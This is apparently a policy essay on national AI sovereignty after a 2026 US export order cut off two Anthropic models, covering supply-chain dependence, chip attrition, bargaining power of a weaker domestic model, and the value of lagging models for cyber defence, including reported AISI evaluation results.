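When a US export order shut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, most users probably fell back on other American models. Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, and the order did not apply to Anthropic's competitors. Sessions in progress ended in errors and new queries went to older models, according to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

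For general work, users lost very little, because Fable 5 scored barely higher on Epoch AI's scale than the best model available in April. Falling back to Mistral Medium 3.5 would have meant a drop of about 19 points. Cyber defenders may have lost more. A typical European company could switch to another American model, so it had no reason to try a national one. The ban therefore showed only what happens when users lose the newest tier for under three weeks, which is much milder than losing all American AI.

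Even this switch took some work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool that could call the banned models, including tools that automatically adopt the latest version. Companies also had to consider whether a substitute met their promises to customers, their data rules and their testing requirements.

A cut-off aimed at one country could last much longer than the June ban, which also hit American customers, who had as much reason as foreigners to want it lifted. An order against a single country would cause less trouble in the United States, and companies can block users by location more easily than by citizenship.

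### What a model depends on

An AI service depends on several layers, and different parties can withdraw them. The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Layer | Who can cut it | How soon users notice | Whether a national model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The company that owns the model, or its government | Within hours | Yes, if it is already installed and tested |
| Cloud operator | The operator, or its government through sanctions | Hours to weeks | Only if it runs on someone else's machines |
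| Data centre | The owner, the power company or an armed attacker | Minutes in an attack, months if a lease ends | No, unless a second site has a copy |
| Chips | The US government, Nvidia or the factories in Taiwan | At the next order, since installed chips keep working | No, though an efficient model needs fewer chips |
| Driver and software updates | Nvidia and other software suppliers | Months to years | A little, if its engineers can maintain the software |
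| Replacement parts | Nvidia, server makers or their governments | Months, as machines fail | No |

A national model replaces only the foreign model. If the national model runs in an American cloud, the US government can still stop it. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google reportedly held almost two-thirds of the global cloud market in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, Microsoft could not guarantee that it would keep serving the court, according to the consultancy HFS Research.

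Running a national model in a single domestic data centre carries a different risk, because the model stops if that centre is knocked out. In March 2026 a strike hit Amazon's data-centre region in Bahrain. HFS Research found that some customers could not move their work elsewhere because data-residency rules tied it to that region.

The lower layers usually fail more slowly. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If that is true, an export ban does not stop the chips a country already has. A driver, the software a computer uses to control a chip, also keeps working without updates. An old driver becomes a problem when someone finds a security hole in it or a new model needs a feature it lacks.

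If access were cut, a government would have months or years to find new chips and software but only hours to replace a model, which is a good reason to have one ready. A downloaded open-weight model would serve this purpose as well as a national one, but either would have to run on machines that a local operator controls.

### What companies sell as sovereignty

Governments can buy some of this protection, and many American companies now offer it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, Stanford HAI, 2026) surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and many smaller companies. It finds that the big companies' products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence.

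Meinhardt and colleagues sort the cloud products into three tiers. In the first, an American company runs the cloud and adds controls over data, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. These keys keep the data private but cannot keep the service running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which the researchers take as an admission that American law still applies to them.

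In the second tier, a local company operates the American technology, as S3NS does in France with Google's cloud and Bleu with Microsoft's. This gives more protection against foreign demands for data, but the technology is still American. The third tier is a disconnected system on the customer's own premises, run by security-cleared local staff. It should keep running after a sudden cut-off, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

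Nvidia sells complete data centres, which it calls "AI factories", and by June 2026 it had led or supported such projects in 25 countries. A customer who later switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite a lot of code, and the rivals that Meinhardt and colleagues name, AMD and Intel, are also American. OpenAI sells localised access to its models but doesn't let customers inspect or modify the underlying systems. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google, so any bias would probably have made these findings more favourable to the companies.

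Smaller companies outside the United States have the same problem indirectly, because they also build on foreign chips, clouds or models. Mistral is less dependent than most, since it could keep serving Large 4 from its own European data centres if the United States cut off Europe. But its chips come from Nvidia, which is also an investor, and its planned expansion would be in trouble as soon as deliveries stopped.

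Microsoft is another link to the United States. In 2024 it invested €15 million in Mistral and began selling Mistral's models through its Azure cloud. A ministry that uses a French model through Azure depends on Microsoft to keep it running. Using the same model on Mistral's machines avoids that dependence, and a ministry that did so might not notice a cut-off for months.

### American control over chips abroad

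A country that owns its machines is still subject to some American rules. A US rule on the remote use of advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop buyers from evading existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

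The rule's remote-use provision targets China and doesn't stop a Korean data centre from serving Korean hospitals. But it shows that the United States is prepared to regulate whom a foreign data centre may serve, as well as who may buy chips. A government that wanted its data centre to serve paying Chinese customers would need American permission.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian state company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American company could install in Malaysia without one. This favours American ownership of data centres in countries whose governments might want their own. Export controls can also slow a national project without stopping it. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Kazakhstan waited a long time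 for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia chips.

### How long a fixed stock of chips lasts

A country that can't buy any more AI chips has to rely on the ones it has, and some of those will fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report, reports 419 unexpected faults that interrupted training over 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. About half of the faults came from the chips or their memory. That is roughly 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or 9% a year.

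If every such fault destroyed a chip, the share still working after t years would be

0.91^t.

About 91% of the chips would still work after one year, 75% after three and 62% after five. Half would be left after a little over seven years. This estimate probably overstates early losses, because technicians can repair some faulty chips. It may understate later ones if chips fail more often as they age, and it leaves out power supplies, cooling pumps and network equipment.

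The capacity left after a cut-off depends heavily on repairs. These chips usually sit eight to a server, and a very large model may need all eight. If one dead chip put a server out of use for good, only 0.91^8, or 47%, of the servers would still work after a year. If technicians could move good chips out of broken servers, they could keep nearly 91% of the capacity. Spare chips equal to a tenth of the stock would cover the first year's losses. For a government worried about a cut-off, spare parts and trained technicians may be a better buy than a slightly stronger model.

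Better software can also make up for lost chips. A country that loses 9% of its chips in a year keeps its capacity if its engineers get 10% more answers out of each remaining chip. People who build models are well placed to make such improvements, so a national laboratory could help offset the loss even though its model cannot replace the chips themselves.

### How many chips essential users need

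The number of chips a country needs in an emergency depends mostly on what people use AI for. DeepSeek published figures in 2025 for one day of running its V3 and R1 models. An average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips produced 168 billion tokens of output that day, or about 93 million per chip, while also reading 608 billion tokens of input. For a similar model and a similar mix of work, the number of chips needed is

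U × T × p / 93 million,

where U is the number of users, T is the output each one needs per day in tokens, and p is the ratio of demand at the busiest time to average demand. The usage figures in this table are assumptions for a country of 50 million people.

| Who gets service | Users | Output per user per day (tokens) | Peak ratio | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential staff who ask questions | 1 million | 20,000 | 3 | 650 |
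| Everyone, asking fewer questions | 50 million | 5,000 | 3 | 8,100 |
| Essential staff who hand over long jobs | 1 million | 1 million | 1.5 | 16,000 |

The peak ratio is lower for long jobs because many of them can run overnight. On these figures, the 768 chips that Motif had for training could answer questions for a million doctors, engineers and officials. The 10,000 chips in South Korea's next programme could answer questions for the whole population, but they could not run AI agents on long jobs for a million essential staff. Training would have to stop during the cutoff because the same chips would be serving users.

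Most operators would probably need more chips than this, because DeepSeek's engineers use their hardware unusually efficiently. An operator a third as efficient would need about 2,000 chips for the first group and 48,000 for the last. Newer chips would lower these numbers, and a bigger model would raise them. Most middle powers could probably still afford to keep a basic service running, but the chips their governments have bought so far don't look sufficient to keep AI agents working throughout the economy. That need will grow as more companies reorganise their work around agents.

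A government would have to decide in advance who gets priority for chips. If it waited until the day of the cut-off, hospitals might have to compete with advertising agencies for them.

### What a cut-off drill would show

In July 2026 the British government asked cloud companies for at least two full-featured regions under UK jurisdiction and for systems that keep running "when global connectivity is limited", Information Matters reported. Such systems could survive some losses of access. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* advises organisations to find out which of their work depends on a few suppliers, what else could do it and how long a move would take. Organisations could test their answers with a drill.

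A government could block all American models at a working tax office for a week without warning. In later rounds it would also block foreign cloud services, software updates and deliveries of parts. It would record how long the office took to resume work, how many staff hours each case then needed and how many mistakes got through.

The first failures would probably come mainly from the setup around the fallback model, not from its quality. Staff might be unable to log in because the login service runs on a foreign cloud. A program might still send its requests to the old model, or instructions written for the old model might work poorly with the fallback. An office that had practised the switch could fix most of this in a day, while an unprepared one might need a week or two.

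In a short cut-off, this delay can matter more than the model. If a cut-off lasts D days, switching takes s days, and the fallback then gives a share v of the usual benefit, the office loses the equivalent of

s + (D − s)(1 − v)

days of AI use. Suppose one office takes ten days to switch to a model that gives 87% of the usual benefit, the figure worked out earlier for a threshold task with an 18-month lag. Another switches in one day to a much weaker model that gives 60%.

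| Length of cut-off | Better model, ten days to switch | Weaker model, one day to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | 11 days lost | 8 days lost |
| 30 days | 13 days lost | 13 days lost |
| One year | 56 days lost | 147 days lost |

The weaker model does better in any cut-off shorter than 30 days, so a government that expects interruptions like the one in June should spend first on practice and on software that can switch models easily. A government that fears a year without American AI has more reason to pay for a better fallback.

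The tax office should run the drill once with the national model and once with a downloaded Chinese model, on the same machines. If it recovers as quickly and works as well with the Chinese model, the national model gives it no extra protection against a sudden loss of supply.

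## Whether a weaker domestic model improves the terms a country can get

A national model could pay for itself even if foreign providers never cut off access, because they may give better terms to customers who can manage without them. *Against Comparative Advantage* counts this among the benefits of a national model. In economics, a party's outside option is what it can fall back on if talks fail. Two well-known theories of how outside options affect a deal disagree most when the option is weak, as a trailing model usually is.

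### Two theories of a fallback

Suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 to a country and costs the provider 10 to supply. Any price between 10 and 100 leaves both sides better off, so they are bargaining over a gain of 90. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that two equally patient bargainers would probably split such a gain equally, which here means a price of 55.

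The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers settle on the price that maximises the product of their gains, each measured against what that side would have without a deal. If the country's fallback is worth d, they choose the price p that maximises

(100 − p − d)(p − 10),

which is p = 55 − d/2. Any improvement in the fallback, however poor the fallback is, lowers the price by half as much.

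Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, object that a fallback should make no difference unless the bargainer would take it. A country that stands to gain 45 from a deal won't leave it for a fallback worth 40. The provider knows this, so the price stays at 55. If the fallback is worth 60, the provider has to leave the country with at least 60, so the price drops to 40. The price is therefore the lower of 55 and 100 − d, where d is the value of the fallback. Economists call this the outside option principle, and it predicted behaviour well in the paper's experiment.

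| The country's best fallback | Price under Nash's theory | Price under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 55 |
| A national model worth 40 | 35 | 55 |
| A free foreign model worth 60 | 25 | 40 |
| Both models | 25 | 40 |
| A free foreign model worth 60 that costs 20 to switch to | 35 | 55 |

If each unit stands for $10 million a year, a national model worth 40 units saves the country $200 million a year under Nash's theory and nothing under the outside option principle. Even under Nash's theory, a $3.5 billion programme like South Korea's would take more than 17 years to pay for itself through better terms alone.

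Which theory applies depends partly on how the country would use its model. Muthoo distinguishes an outside option, which ends the talks for good if a party takes it, from an inside option, which a party enjoys while the talks continue. A woman selling her house has an outside option if another buyer has made her a firm offer, and an inside option because she can live in the house until she sells it. Nash's formula suits inside options. If a ministry can work with the national model during a dispute and return to the American one afterwards, a model worth 40 makes waiting less painful and brings the price down to 35. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before it faced the miners' union. If switching means rebuilding so much software that the ministry could not easily go back, the national model is an outside option, and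 a weak one does not lower the price. A ministry that can switch models in a day therefore has more bargaining power than one that has the same model but needs months to switch.

The outside option principle also implies that a mediocre national model is more likely to help a country the weaker its bargaining position is. Muthoo points out that the more patient side gets more of the gain, and that poor countries tend to be less patient than rich ones. Suppose the provider can hold out long enough to take four-fifths of the gain. A country with no fallback then pays 82 and keeps only 18. A national model worth 40 would be better than that deal, so it would bring the price down to 60.

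### Better alternatives that already exist

Whichever theory is right, only a country's best fallback affects the price it can negotiate. If it can already download a Chinese model worth 60, adding a national model worth 40 doesn't change the price. The national model could start to affect the price if Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights and the last free model became obsolete, or if the country could not use Chinese models for the work it was bargaining over.

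An open-weight national model also helps other countries bargain. A Spanish ministry can threaten to switch to Mistral's Large 4 as easily as a French one can, so backing the model gives France no special advantage in price talks.

For ordinary purchases, most countries already have a better fallback than a Chinese or national model, because they can buy from another American company. If Google offered a comparable model for 30, a country could gain 70 by leaving OpenAI. This competition may help a buyer more than the outside option principle predicts. Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller who can deal with either of two buyers, and shows that the price can settle anywhere from half of what the keener buyer would pay to all of it. A country choosing between two sellers is in the same position with the roles reversed.

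If the US government restricts all American AI companies at once, a country can no longer switch from one to another. A national model is then worth more, but the country is bargaining with a government, which may want something other than money.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, gives some support for building a modest alternative. In their theory, a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so a little diversification adds a lot of security. A country that gets all its AI from the United States would gain more from moving the first tenth elsewhere than from moving a later tenth. But it could get that first tenth from a downloaded model without building its own, and a national model trained on Nvidia chips does not diversify the supply of chips.

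### When a threat to leave works

The provider has to believe that the country would switch, and the cost of switching is a good guide to whether it would. Under the outside option principle, a switching cost of 20 in the example cancels the whole benefit of a free model worth 60. These costs can build up unnoticed. Chatham House warns that a customer gradually becomes tied to a supplier through its programming interfaces, its data formats and staff who know only its products. It recommends that governments require suppliers' systems to work with one another. For a government that already has a decent fallback, such a requirement may improve its terms more cheaply than a better model would.

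Politicians can also make a threat more believable by making it embarrassing to back down. Muthoo gives the example of a government that makes public promises before trade talks so that it has little room to make concessions. A prime minister who has told voters that the tax office will run on a national model could use that promise as leverage with an American supplier. But if the other side makes a conflicting promise, the talks can stall.

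Even a believable threat to leave works only if the other side minds losing the customer. A company that charges 55 for a service that costs it 10 loses 45 when the customer leaves, but a government that withholds a model because it fears misuse loses nothing it cares about. When the US government lifted its ban on Fable 5, it got security commitments from Anthropic in exchange. Suppose a government would need 60 to make up for the security risk, on top of the 10 that the service costs. A country with no fallback might pay up to 100, so a deal is possible, but a country with a national model worth 40 would pay no more than 60, so there is no deal. If the country is refused, its national model still leaves it better off than having nothing, but the model doesn't get the country access.

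A government that uses access to extract a political favour falls between these cases. A domestic fallback helps here because it limits how much the country would give up for access. If frontier access is worth 100 and the domestic model is worth 40, no concession worth more than 60 makes sense.

In an earlier essay on middle powers, Leicht argues that commercial incentives are enough to keep AI available to other countries while it remains mainly a civilian technology. He doubts they would be enough if state-run projects held the best models, and compares allies' chances of getting those models to their difficulty in getting nuclear weapons. He wants countries to bargain early with things the leading country needs, such as industrial capacity, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. If they do, a national model that arrives in 2028 may miss the best time to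 negotiate.

### HIV drugs in Brazil

Brazil has used its own production capacity to bargain with foreign drug companies that held monopolies. Its health ministry began making generic HIV drugs in the 1990s, and the country started to recognise drug patents in 1997. From 2001 the ministry threatened to issue compulsory licences, which let a government have a patented drug made without the patent owner's consent. The threats led to price talks on five drugs.

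*Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* (Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues, 2007) estimates that lower prices for patented drugs saved Brazil about $1.2 billion between 2001 and 2005. Over the same period, the country's domestically made generics cost $110 million more than the cheapest foreign ones of acceptable quality. If Brazil needed its own production to get the discounts, it saved about eleven dollars for each extra dollar it spent on generics. That ratio is probably too high, because the savings estimate assumes that patented drugs would otherwise have kept their old prices, and companies were cutting HIV drug prices in other developing countries too.

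Brazil's results also varied widely by drug. In 2006 it paid $1,380 per patient per year for lopinavir–ritonavir, 72% less than other middle-income countries. For tenofovir it paid $1,327, more than their average of $1,186. Brazil did best where foreign generics were about to appear. In May 2006 the Indian company Cipla launched generic tenofovir at $700 a year, and at about the same time the American company Gilead halved its price for the drug in Brazil. Brazil had less success with atazanavir, which had no approved generic rival. *Strategies for price reduction of HIV medicines under a monopoly situation*, which covers purchases from 2005 to 2013, found that Brazil paid more than international reference prices for atazanavir and that buying more of it did not seem to lower the price.

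This pattern suggests that Indian factories helped Brazil at least as much as its own did. When talks over another drug, efavirenz, failed in 2007, Brazil issued a compulsory licence and at first imported the generic version. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* puts the saving at about $30 million a year. Brazil's public laboratories could turn active ingredients into pills but had to import most of those ingredients from China and India. Brazil was therefore like a country with a free foreign AI model worth 60 as well as a national one worth 40.

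Domestic capacity probably still gave Brazil some bargaining power. Nunn and colleagues think that middle-income countries without a drug industry have less of it, and that Brazil might lose some if the ministry stopped making generics. *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil* (Meiners, Sagaon-Teyssier and colleagues, 2011) analysed the prices Brazil paid from 1996 to 2009 and concluded that patent holders tended to set prices to head off both compulsory licences and generic competitors.

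A trailing model is a much weaker threat than a generic drug, though. A generic pill contains the same drug as the original, so it is worth nearly as much to the patient. If Brazil could make or buy a drug worth 100 for 10, its fallback was worth 90, and under both theories the patent holder's price then falls to its cost. International trade rules also helped Brazil, because they allow compulsory licences in a public health emergency. No similar rule lets a government make its own copy of a closed model's weights.

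### Galileo and GPS

Europe's Galileo satellites are a better precedent for bargaining with a government that has security concerns. The US military runs GPS, which is free to use, so price was not at stake. *GPS versus Galileo* says that until May 2000 the United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian signal to about 100 metres. Europe decided to spend €3.6 billion on its own system, partly because it feared the Americans might switch GPS off or degrade it in a crisis.

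In 1996 President Clinton promised to stop degrading the GPS signal by 2006. He did so in 2000, and Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, attributes the change partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo. American officials worried that continued degradation would encourage other countries to build their own systems. Galileo's first test satellite was not launched until December 2005, so Europe seems to have gained something from a system that was still only planned, though at most it hastened a change that Washington had already promised.

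The later talks produced a clearer exchange of concessions. Galileo's planned signal overlapped with a new American military signal, so the US armed forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war without also jamming their own signal. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, an account by one of the European negotiators, describes how Europe dropped the part of its open signal that caused this problem over four years of talks. In return, according to Lewis, the United States accepted Galileo as an independent system and adopted the European signal structure for future civilian GPS. The 2004 agreement also requires each side to consult the other before effectively making any one civilian system compulsory, according to the Commerce Department's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*.

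Galileo therefore shows that a rival system can influence a government that isn't selling anything. But Galileo had two advantages that a trailing model lacks. It was expected to be more accurate than GPS, to about four metres against 10 to 20 metres for the single civilian GPS signal. It also threatened to interfere with American military operations, which gave Washington a strong reason to negotiate. A French or Korean model that trails the frontier by a year does not interfere with an American one.

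The closest AI equivalent would be a national model that many countries adopted. *Against Comparative Advantage* suggests such a model could push American companies to release stronger open models, but it would first have to win users from Chinese open models.

### Evidence from AI contracts

*Against Comparative Advantage* cites no AI contract in which a national model changed the price or the terms. It mentions the American offer of Mythos to selected Japanese banks but doesn't link the offer to Japan's plans for its own model. The United Arab Emirates had a state-backed model, Falcon, before it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. Chatham House attributes the concessions the country won to its capital, energy and geopolitical position.

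Market prices also suggest that cheap substitutes have a limited effect, since many OpenRouter customers paid more for closed models even when an open one scored higher. But those were list prices, and a government that signs a large contract may get an unpublished discount.

Researchers could get better evidence by collecting the prices that American companies quote to ministries in several countries before and after one of those countries gets a usable national model. South Korea might be a good case if its finalists, due in February 2027, are much better in Korean than in other languages, since they would then be a fallback mainly for Koreans. If quotes to Korean ministries fell and quotes to similar ministries in Taiwan did not, the Korean model would probably be part of the reason. The comparison should also cover other terms, such as how much notice a provider must give before withdrawing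 a model and whether the customer can keep a copy on its own machines.

With enough contracts, researchers could also tell which theory fits better. Under Nash's theory, discounts should grow steadily as the fallback improves, even among the weakest models. Under the outside option principle, discounts should stay at zero until the fallback is good enough for the customer to switch to it, and then grow twice as fast as under Nash's theory.

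## Cyber defence with a model one or two years behind

A ministry negotiating the price of a model can usually wait a few months for a better deal, but one protecting a power grid may not have that time, because attackers' models keep improving. Defenders do several different jobs, though, and attackers compete with them directly in only some. In those jobs, a lag may be as harmful as it is in share trading.

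Most cyber defence work concerns flaws, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do something its makers never intended. Defenders have to find flaws, judge which are real and dangerous, write fixes and install them on every machine. They also watch their networks for intruders and respond when one gets in. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Step | What decides success | What an 18-month lag costs |
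|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Who finds each one first | A great deal, unless someone else reports the flaw |
| Judging them | Telling real and dangerous flaws from false alarms | Much staff time |
| Writing fixes | Whether the fix works and breaks nothing else | Some staff time |
| Installing fixes | How fast each organisation tests and schedules updates | Little |
| Watching networks | Noticing at least one of an intruder's actions | Uncertain, since newer attackers may be quieter |
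| Responding | Speed, and authority to disconnect machines | Little, if staff have prepared |

### What Mythos and its successors changed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Some of its tests are short puzzles, and others are simulated company networks that a model has to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that, in Anthropic's own work, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for the company's previous flagship.

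Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed one of the simulated networks too, so the jump was not limited to Anthropic. In May, a newer version of Mythos took over a second network, which the first version had failed to take over, in three out of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

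AISI has also tested Chinese open-weight models on "The Last Ones", most recently with its American counterpart, CAISI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 in 10 |
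| GLM-5.2 (open) | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Best American models in July 2026 (closed) | Various | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Kimi K3 did much worse at turning known flaws into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target in 41 cases, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the answers of American models, whose safeguards block answers about advanced hacking. A national model trained this way may trail further in cyber work than in general ability.

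AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about four months after Sol, in mid-November. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the newer model's typical cost at $168 and its fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes.

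Real attacks would be harder in some ways than AISI's test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and that the network was small and had no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore shows what a new model can do to a fairly careful organisation with nobody watching its network.

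Few national models could do anything similar. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a frontier model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model L months behind can handle tasks

2^(−L/4.7)

times as long as the frontier model can. That is 64% for a lag of three months, 7% for 18 months and 3% for two years. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so the true figures are probably lower.

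### Whether older models find the same flaws

Judging models by long attacks may overstate what defenders need, since a defender who only wants to find a flaw does not have to take over a network. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, and the models recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the system of tools and expertise around a model matters most, though Fort's company, AISLE, sells such a system.

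Another security company, Semgrep, objected that the small models had too much help. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, no model found the flaw when given the whole file to search. The models came closer when given only the function that contained the flaw, but they identified it reliably only when given a precise description of how it worked. A defender has that description only after somebody has found the flaw.

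AISLE replied with a tool that searches an entire program without hints. *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected one of the best-known flaws that Mythos found, using a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The tool also found new bugs that the software's maintainers confirmed. This answers much of Semgrep's objection, but a search tool is useful only if it doesn't raise more false alarms than people can check.

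Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches nine of the ten. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of the sound functions, the share of its alarms that are real is

9 / (9 + 9,990f).

| Sound functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Checking time, at an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 0.9% | 1,008 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 8% | 109 hours |
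| 0.1% | 10 | 47% | 19 hours |

All three models find the same nine flaws, but a skilled person would need more than half a working year to check the first model's alarms and only a few days to check the last's. An older model may be able to make up some of the difference by rechecking its own alarms, which would be cheap. At the developers' list prices, a long run of AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, attackers can build the same kind of tool around a newer model, and they need only one good flaw, while the defender has to find them all.

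The evidence on how often Mythos itself raises false alarms is mixed. Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, says only one of Mythos's five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a real vulnerability.

### The head start from early access

Companies with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks then issued a release with more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on.

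The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, two months later. Attackers who want a model without safeguards have to wait longer for an open-weight one, and AISI describes that wait as preparation time for defenders. A national model 18 months behind gives defenders no preparation time, because by the time it can find a flaw, attackers will have been able to do so for a year or more.

Software repairs also benefit other countries. A hospital in Lisbon that updates its browser benefits from Mythos without having any AI of its own. But American companies are unlikely to examine a tax program used only in Portugal, and the tax office may not want to send its code abroad. A national or downloaded model is most useful for this kind of local software.

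Early access depends on Washington's permission, as the June order showed. Anthropic had extended Mythos to more than 150 additional organisations a few days before the order. Over a hundred security and technology executives wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a ban by nationality could also break up security teams with foreign members and slow their repairs.

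For at least 18 days, any European team that had been checking code with Mythos 5 had to stop or use a weaker model. Even with that interruption, a team with early access is more than 17 months ahead of one whose model trails by 18 months. The interruption would have to last over a year before the steadier national model became the better choice, and by then a downloaded model would probably be better than both.

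### The repair backlog

If repairs cannot keep up with discoveries, a better model for finding flaws adds little. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to a notice quoted by Openwall (2026), a software security site. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that by November VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain each project.

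The two counts may not match exactly, but they suggest that maintainers received about 29 new reports for every flaw they fixed. The share fixed fell from 6% to 4%. Some maintainers probably repair flaws without telling Anthropic, and some reports will be wrong, because Anthropic sent many of them without outside review. Even so, eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

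Anthropic's dashboard lists 37,966 candidate flaws, and at least 28,000 of them have been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported to a maintainer. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a flaw counts as repaired once the project has a fix. Every organisation that uses the software still has to install that fix.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, they would use only about 70 of the 4,866 unrepaired flaws, and a team that knew which ones they were could fix them in weeks. But the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the figure for all of 2025, so if the share is unchanged, attackers are using about twice as many flaws. A newer model is better at predicting which flaws attackers will use, because it can more often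 show that an attack works. A team with an older model may therefore have to repair more flaws to be equally safe.

A defender writing a fix is not competing with an attacker's model, but the work is still difficult. If fixes for security flaws succeed about as often as other code does on FrontierCode 2.0, a maintainer would have to read about five fixes from Mistral Large 4 to find a good one, compared with only two from Claude Fable 5.2. Maintainers' time is the scarce resource, so a weaker model could lengthen their queue unless automatic tests reject most of its bad fixes first.

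An older model is safer to use for installing fixes. It can list which offices run the affected program, read the update notes, try the update on a copy of the system and draft the notice to staff. Many organisations are slow at this work, and none of it requires outwitting an attacker. For widely used software that a frontier model has already searched, repair and installation therefore seem to be bigger bottlenecks than finding flaws, and a trailing model can help more with installation than with repair. For local software that nobody has searched, finding flaws may still be the main bottleneck.

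### Watching a network with an older model

AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommend AI for detecting intrusions and responding to them as well as for strengthening systems, in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. A defender here has an advantage, because the intruder has to go unnoticed at every step and the defender has to notice only one. If a monitor spots each action with probability d, an intruder who needs n steps escapes notice with probability

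(1 − d)^n.

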